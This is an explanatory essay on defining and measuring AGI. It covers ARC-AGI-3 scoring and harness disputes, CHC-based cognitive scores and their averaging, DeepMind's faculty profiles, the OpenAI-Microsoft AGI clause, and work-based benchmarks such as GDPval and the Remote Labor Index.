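The human figure is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. If that figure is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, an AI that finished the first three as efficiently as people and then got stuck would score 40%. If it had taken twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%.

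The same formula lowers human scores. Someone who needs 1.4 times the median number of actions gets about 51% for a level, and someone who gives up gets nothing for the remaining levels. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test launched, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on one version of the test, and by late November models from Google and Anthropic were close behind on ARC Prize's *Results* page. Each generation of the benchmark has lasted less time than the one before.

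| Test | Released | Early best score | Later | Best by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 55.5% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits (March 2025) | 54% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 100% |

The *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, but its score for Astra matches the higher of the two that started a dispute.

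### One model, two scores

The dispute began before Astra. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

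OpenAI's comparison between its own two settings changed the harness but kept the model and the games the same. This makes it more informative than the comparison in some coverage between the 38.3% and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored. Opus 5's score came from the private games, which are harder, and Sol had scored only 7.8% on those with the official harness.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies' different settings might make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and cost.

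When Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

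| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were measured at different effort settings. When both are set to "high", the gap is 45 points rather than 37. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

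TNW also corrected a widely shared comparison that it had published. It had compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, which exaggerated the improvement between the models. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

With the Standard harness, a model can remember its earlier ideas only through its notes. Its score therefore depends partly on how well it takes notes, and underestimates how well it could solve the games with an ordinary memory. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their earlier ideas. But note-taking is also a useful ability, and the Standard harness gives every company's model the same chance to show it. The foundation now reports both scores, but it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games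 with the Standard harness, and Astra falls well short by that test.

For deciding whether AGI exists, Burnell and colleagues' argument for testing the whole product applies here because the adapter contains no information about the games. The argument would not justify using a harness that included hints for solving the games, because much of the score would then be due to the people who wrote the hints.

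The foundation's paper reports that researchers at Duke University built a specialised harness around Opus 4.6 while working with three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another public game, and left it at 0% in yet another. The paper treats this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the original three, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on another.

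### Does a perfect score mean AGI?

The foundation had said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. After Astra's result, it called the model a big step forward and repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation acknowledged that they lack the complexity of the real world.

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing a game that people learn in eight minutes is therefore good evidence that a system isn't AGI. Passing all 135 games would remove one reason for doubt but wouldn't show that a system is AGI, because the games are a small sample of the skills people can learn. The foundation has released a harder test each time AI caught up, and it describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". This could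 look like moving the goalposts, but it is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI.

Astra's result contradicts the foundation's expectation that AI might have to explore much more than people did, even when it solved the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Earlier in the year, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had described highly efficient adaptation by machines as "still well outside our reach", at least for the kind that produces major innovations. Astra now adapts efficiently to small games, a narrower achievement but the one the test was designed to measure.

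The choice of human baseline also matters. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder private games with the Standard harness, while OpenAI estimates that an average person would score 48% on the easier public ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring formula makes this one plausible. If AGI means matching a typical person, Astra may have done that on these games with either harness.

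A system that is efficient in actions can still be expensive to run. At high effort with the adapter, Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

A bigger problem for Chollet's definition is that the test counts only what a system does after a game starts, while his formula also includes everything it learned beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and outsiders don't know how many similar games it practised on. OpenAI had known the format for months. The foundation tries to discount training aimed at the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data. People also start with years of experience and whatever evolution gave them,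 so a full comparison would need numbers nobody has for either side. On a literal reading of Chollet's definition, Astra could rate far below a person even if it scored 100% on every game.

The benchmark tested only part of his definition, so the perfect scores don't refute it. They also don't show that the benchmark failed, because it measured how quickly systems learn unfamiliar games. The leading systems went from almost complete failure to better than the human median in a few months. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, training history wouldn't matter, so the scores would count as evidence of intelligence, though only from a small, hand-picked set of environments.

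ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Such tests would depart from the series' aim of setting tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines, since very few people have made a scientific discovery or built a better AI model. It may be getting difficult to invent short on-screen tasks that most people can learn and the best AI systems can't.

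## Can tests of human cognition give machines an AGI score?

Psychologists have been writing tests of human ability for more than a century, and many of those tests can be given to a machine with little change. An IQ test covers many abilities, so it might measure generality better than a set of small games. But anyone who uses one on AI has to assume that a machine needs the same abilities people have, and decide how to combine the results.

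### The general factor

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at spatial puzzles, even though the two tasks have little in common. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, or g. The link between tests is fairly loose. If two IQ-style tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score 115 on one will average 107.5 on the other.

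The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory puts g at the top of a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities below it, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and processing speed. More than 80 narrow abilities come below those. Researchers derived the hierarchy through factor analysis, a way of finding a small number of underlying abilities that would explain why some test scores rise and fall together. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow CHC.

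### Do machines have a g?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single component, similar to g, explains 90% of the variation in their scores, which is far more than g usually explains in people.

But the component also rises with release date. Later models usually have more computing power and better training, so they beat earlier ones at almost everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would do better on every test. The 90% may therefore reflect the differences in the models' release dates, and provide little evidence about how abilities are related within a single model.

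The calculation also misses any ability that every model lacks. If all 19 models forget every conversation, they all score zero for remembering, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. Because people's abilities correlate, a psychologist can test a few and make a reasonable guess about the rest. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what she did yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for remembering. Human tests can still measure a machine's abilities, but each ability needs its own test.

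In some areas, questions that are harder for people also seem to be harder for AI models. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports how models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the WAIS-IV, a standard IQ test for adults. On a similar set of subtests, the models' accuracy fell as the questions got harder, as you would expect with people. The exception was semantic knowledge, where the models stayed close to perfect at every level of difficulty.

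### Ten domains, ten points each

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues built the best-known AGI score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. They chose this theory because they consider it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
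| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
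| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of these tasks are easy for people, but GPT-5 failed roughly half of the assessment. In memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas quickly but none of the four for avoiding made-up answers. One example question is what Napoleon's key strategy was in his South African campaign. A good answer would point out that he never fought there.

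The zero for memory storage covers remembering links between things, the gist of stories and films, and exact details such as an address. GPT-5 can take in a very long document and answer questions about it, but Hendrycks and colleagues credit that to reading and working memory. They use the term "capability contortion" for cases where one ability masks the lack of another. They object that holding everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also consider relying on a search engine a contortion, because it can supply a fact but doesn't give a model memories of its own.

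OpenAI had already added a feature in April 2025 that lets ChatGPT refer back to past conversations. If the whole product is tested, as Burnell and colleagues' rule requires, the score for storage might be above zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same model different scores.

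### How much depends on the weights?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the approach with fixing its domains in advance. A company that dropped memory from the list after its model failed the memory test would have to admit the change. But CHC theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines or how much each domain should count. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

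Hendrycks and colleagues' list also leaves out six of the 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and the control of movement. They score long-term storage and retrieval separately, although the two are a single ability among the 16. If you merge the two and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 gets 61% instead of 57%.

Including physical abilities changes the score more. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also takes its domains from CHC theory, but splits them into two equally weighted categories. One is sensory and motor ability, so a system that could do everything except sense and move would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues would give that system a much higher score using the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same split and justifies it by the importance of the body in human thought.

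### What would a 2026 model score?

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 missed 43 points, of which 22 were for the three kinds of memory, 17 for vision, hearing and speed, and only four for reasoning and general knowledge. These missed points give some idea of what its successors could gain.

Much of the most publicised progress since then would therefore barely change the total. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model would earn no extra points for solving famous open problems. Better performance on unfamiliar puzzles, such as the ARC tests, could add at most three points for reasoning.

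Thompson's *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* records two results from October 2026 that are relevant to the missing points for memory. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon couldn't answer a question correctly, it made up an answer 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google Research also described a training method that alternates "wake" and "sleep" phases. A model trained this way learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and retained both. Models trained with other methods lost the first language when they learned the second. If developers used the method to train a general-purpose model, that model could earn points for storage, but learning a language during training still falls short of remembering what a user said last week.

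### What an average hides

Suppose one system scores 60 in all ten domains, and another scores 100 in six domains and zero in four. Both have an ordinary average of 60, even though the first is mediocre at everything and the second might be excellent at mathematics but unable to see, hear, remember or plan.

The two systems have different geometric means, which are calculated by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. The first system's is still 60, but the second's is zero because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

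Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an AGI score should work more like this. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because reasoning relies on working memory, for example, and learning relies on long-term memory. Strength in one can't make up for failure in another. His formula covers a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

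Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1 and calls a high result a sign of coherence.

| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
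| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's total, a point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since the model scored zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth, which keeps the formula from breaking down when p is negative. If he had used one thousandth, the geometric mean would be about 31%. The coherence score varies less, staying roughly between 20% and 30% whichever tiny number replaces the zeros.

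The score is much more sensitive to the range of p. When p is negative, a single zero reduces GPT-5's result to almost nothing, so half of the range contributes very little. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 would give about 45%. The choice of range changes the score by about 20 percentage points, and Fourati's reasons for his choice don't come from CHC theory.

A deaf woman who got full marks in nine domains and zero for auditory processing would have an ordinary average of 90%, but a coherence score of about 38% by Fourati's method. She would be among the most capable people alive, so the formula can penalize a zero in one domain too heavily. A total lack of long-term memory is far more disabling than deafness, but a score that treats all ten domains alike can't reflect that.

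Fourati also argues that his scores agree better with difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to 58%. This agreement was probably a coincidence, because the best models now score over 90% on that benchmark, and it doesn't test whether a model remembers anything the next day.

The choice of average also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. Suppose a new model matches GPT-5 in everything else but scores three out of ten for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be about 60%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would more than double, from 24% to roughly 55%. A forecaster who extended the trend in ordinary averages would therefore expect AGI much later than one who extended the trend in coherence scores.

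Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the basic objection that a total score can hide a critical failure. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

### Thompson's objections

Thompson attacked the paper the same month on *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. He thinks AGI has always meant the abilities of the median human, so a test based on well-educated adults raises the standard just as AI is about to meet it. He considers CHC theory too controversial to build on, and he rejects any definition of AGI that doesn't require a body. He also accuses the paper of bias because one co-author is a long-time AI critic at New York University, evidently Gary Marcus.

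He has a point about the human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything the test covers, which goes well beyond an ordinary education. Most graduates would probably miss some points. But AGI hasn't always meant matching the median human, since neither Gubrud's definition nor the one in Goertzel's book mentions an average person.

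Thompson quotes McGrew, a leading proponent of CHC theory and a co-author of the paper, as saying that g is "a statistical artifact". This matters less for the ten ability scores than for their total. The paper tests each ability separately and never measures g, so its finding that GPT-5 can't remember what happened the day before holds whichever theory of human intelligence is right. But if no single general ability underlies the ten scores, their sum is only a convenient summary, and the 57% total isn't a percentage of any real quantity.

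The disagreement over whether AGI must include physical abilities is mostly about terminology. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The paper's 33 authors hold a wide range of views, which weakens the charge of bias, and anyone who distrusts their grading can repeat it.

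Thompson contrasts GPT-5's score with his own 88% for OpenAI's o3, which he calls the comparable model behind GPT-5's thinking mode. But his whole countdown stood at 88%, a figure that also reflects what robots and other companies' models can do, and he never tested o3 on a list of abilities. He has no entry for GPT-5 itself. The countdown stood at 94% the month before GPT-5's release and 95% the month after.

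His objections can't explain the gap between 57% and 88%. A lower human standard would raise GPT-5's score, but even with full marks for everything except the three kinds of memory, it would get only 78%. The median human can remember what happened yesterday, so a lower standard wouldn't help GPT-5 on memory. Adding an eleventh domain for physical skill would lower its score to 52%, because it doesn't have a body.

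### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks of its own. The 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, places AI systems on a grid by how well they perform and how general they are. The paper rates ChatGPT as "Emerging", one step below "Competent". The "Emerging" level is for systems at least as good as an unskilled person. But the paper didn't include a set of tests, so people could easily disagree about a system's level.

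In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a testing method that divides cognition into ten faculties, based on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues don't score some of these faculties separately, including attention and metacognition. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed throughout, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

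Besides staying private, each test should target a particular ability, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Tasks also need to vary in difficulty and format, because a model might do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer.

Burnell and colleagues would then give the same tests to a representative sample of adults, so they could state what share of people a system beats. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists had already used on people, but didn't run the adapted versions on a human sample.

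The result is a profile of ten percentiles that aren't combined into a total. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 10% at learning, and nobody has to decide how much the first score makes up for the second. The framework doesn't set a percentile at which AGI begins. According to the framework, a system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. The framework calls for further checks before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

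Few people would beat the median in all ten faculties. If people's abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Abilities are correlated because of the general factor, g, and if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. The test therefore requires a better all-round profile than the great majority of people have, so a system that failed it might still be as capable as a typical adult.

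### What the Kaggle contest produced

The paper's profiles describe three imaginary systems, because good private tests don't yet exist for much of the list. To fill the largest gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, anyone could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, half of it for four grand-prize winners.

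One of the four was GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at Eros GenAI. Eros Innovation's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) explains that GAUGE measures how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. The two can conflict, since a model might say it is only 40% sure of a drug dose and then recommend the dose anyway. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models from four families, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

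This is useful progress on one faculty, though the press release doesn't include the models' results or a comparison with people. A full profile would need tests of similar quality for all ten faculties and a large sample of people to take them.

On 24 November, Google DeepMind released a simpler test, *Humanity's First Exam*, a Kaggle benchmark of 544 prompts. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a test of reliability. Models have to answer easy, everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). A second contest, with $50,000 in prizes, asks the public for more tasks on which the best models still make mistakes.

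An average score can hide this sort of unreliability. A model that answers each question correctly 99% of the time looks almost perfect on an ordinary test. But if it had to answer every question ten times, it would get about 10% of them wrong at least once. If a person did the same with simple questions over a day, her colleagues would worry, however good she was at calculus.

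## What if AGI is defined by the work it can do?

Some definitions of AGI judge a machine by the work it can do, just as employers mostly judge people by their work rather than by psychological tests. A system that forgets everything overnight could still be AGI on these definitions if it can do the work. OpenAI's definition is one of these, and until April 2026 a contract with Microsoft made a lot of money depend on when OpenAI reached AGI.

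### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson required only that employers could automate the jobs, not that they had done so, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The sample jobs in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), include physical ones such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide.

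MIRI suggests running the test with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It admits this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. But it argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

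### "Most economically valuable work"

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system must be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose a town has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $50,000 each. An AI system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers can do 57% of the town's work if you count wages, but only 40% if you count jobs.

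"Valuable" is just as hard to define, because AI changes prices. If the system does the office work for a tenth of what it used to cost, that work is now worth $400,000 a year, while the manual work is still worth $3 million. The system's share of the valuable work then falls from 57% to 12%. A usable definition would have to fix prices at some date and deal with unpaid work, such as looking after your own children, which has no price.

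"Outperform" could mean producing better work, or producing equally good work faster or more cheaply. A system that drafts slightly worse contracts than a good lawyer for a thousandth of her fee would be the better choice for many clients, but it's unclear whether it outperforms her. The charter also doesn't specify whether to compare the system with an average lawyer or an excellent one.

The charter doesn't mention physical work either, which Andrej Karpathy includes in his definition of AGI and Greg Brockman leaves out. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work at all.

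The AI Impacts surveys remove some of this vagueness by asking about every task or every occupation, but that makes the milestone much harder to reach.

### The Microsoft contract

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI and promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building it first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Judging whether the trigger applies requires deciding what counts as success.

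For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

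The best-known threshold comes from a press report, not published terms. In December 2024 the news site The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Under it, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The reported wording requires the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could perhaps have claimed AGI before earning them.

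Profit is an odd measure of generality. A company could make $100 billion from one very good drug, while the developer of a system that could do any job might make almost nothing if three competitors sold equally good systems and drove the price down.

New terms that Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement didn't define AGI or name the panel's members. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, so the contract evidently contained one. OpenAI (2026) announced simpler terms on 27 April.

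| What was at stake | Published terms, October 2025 | Published terms, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

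Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a tenth of it. (The real percentage isn't in either announcement.) Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved $5 billion if the panel had verified AGI a year earlier. The panel would have had to make that decision using an unpublished definition, about a technology experts disagree on.

Under the April terms, the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement never mentions AGI. Willison takes this to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. That is the natural reading, but the companies published only the main terms, not the contract.

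Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the October deal made so much depend on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would "define what that means" when the time came. A vague target is less of a problem when no payment depends on it, but it lets the company judge its own success.

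### GDPval

Researchers have also tried to measure work directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. The researchers chose occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks. People in these occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year.

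Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task typically includes reference files and requires a finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Another expert from the same occupation grades the model's work by comparing it with a professional's, without being told which is which.

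When the test came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. The best newer model OpenAI tested later reached about 74%.

Two experts grading the same work agreed on which piece was better only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Good layout may also have swayed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for slide decks but only 14% for plain text, although the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations.

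A more capable model doesn't always do better at this sort of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had just scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have stopped work too early.

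### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test from complete freelance projects. They paid freelancers for samples of their past work, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and collected 240 projects in areas such as animation, architecture, game development, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than about 12, and the average price was $633.

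An AI system gets the written brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators judged about 46% of the AI deliverables to be poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted. One common failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The systems did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

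In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The rate had grown more than sixfold in about nine months, but some of that increase came from the testers using better harnesses.

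The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations, drawing on their own work | Past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork |
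| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Human baseline | A professional's finished work | The freelancer's finished work |
| Grading | An expert compares unlabelled pieces of work | Three evaluators vote on whether a client would accept it |
| Best at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest result | About 74% | 15.8% (July 2026) |

### Why one model scored 39% and 1.7%

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from differences in the tests and the harnesses.

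The type of work probably matters most. GDPval contains many documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models are good at producing. The Remote Labor Index has many more projects that require the system to look at a 3D model, watch a video or play a game to see whether it works. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because systems couldn't check their own work and fix the mistakes.

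The freelance projects are also longer, so small chances of failure add up. In a project with ten parts, raising the success rate on each part from 80% to 95% would raise the success rate on the whole project from 11% to 60%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore produce a sudden rise in the automation rate, which may partly explain the increase between October 2025 and July 2026.

Stricter grading is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, a usable report counts as a loss if the professional's was better. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", so a reasonable client might have accepted some of it.

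If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index kept growing as fast as they did in those nine months, the best system would pass about 58% of the projects in April 2027 and 91% in early 2028. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but the calculation shows that a low score today does not rule out very high scores before 2030.

Even perfect scores on both tests wouldn't show that AI can do most jobs. Both leave out physical work and any task that requires talking to a client or colleague. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on confidential data, a company's own software or unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean AI could automate whole digital professions. When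 Patwardhan and colleagues cut GPT-5's instructions to less than half their length, so it had to work out more for itself, it did worse.

### From ability to use

AI may be able to do a job years before it is used for that job. Patwardhan and colleagues describe adoption and economic growth as lagging indicators of what AI can do, because companies first have to change their procedures and governments may have to change their rules. Even at Anthropic, staff reported a far larger speed-up in their own work than METR estimated in the rate at which the models were improving.

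Checking is one of the largest costs. GPT-5 finished a GDPval task about 90 times faster than an expert and for less than a dollar. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review the result, compared with 404 minutes to do the task herself. If she tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the time she needs is

time = model's time + 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404

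With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, so she works only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. If she keeps asking the model to try again until it succeeds, she works 1.39 times as fast. The older GPT-4o would slow her down.

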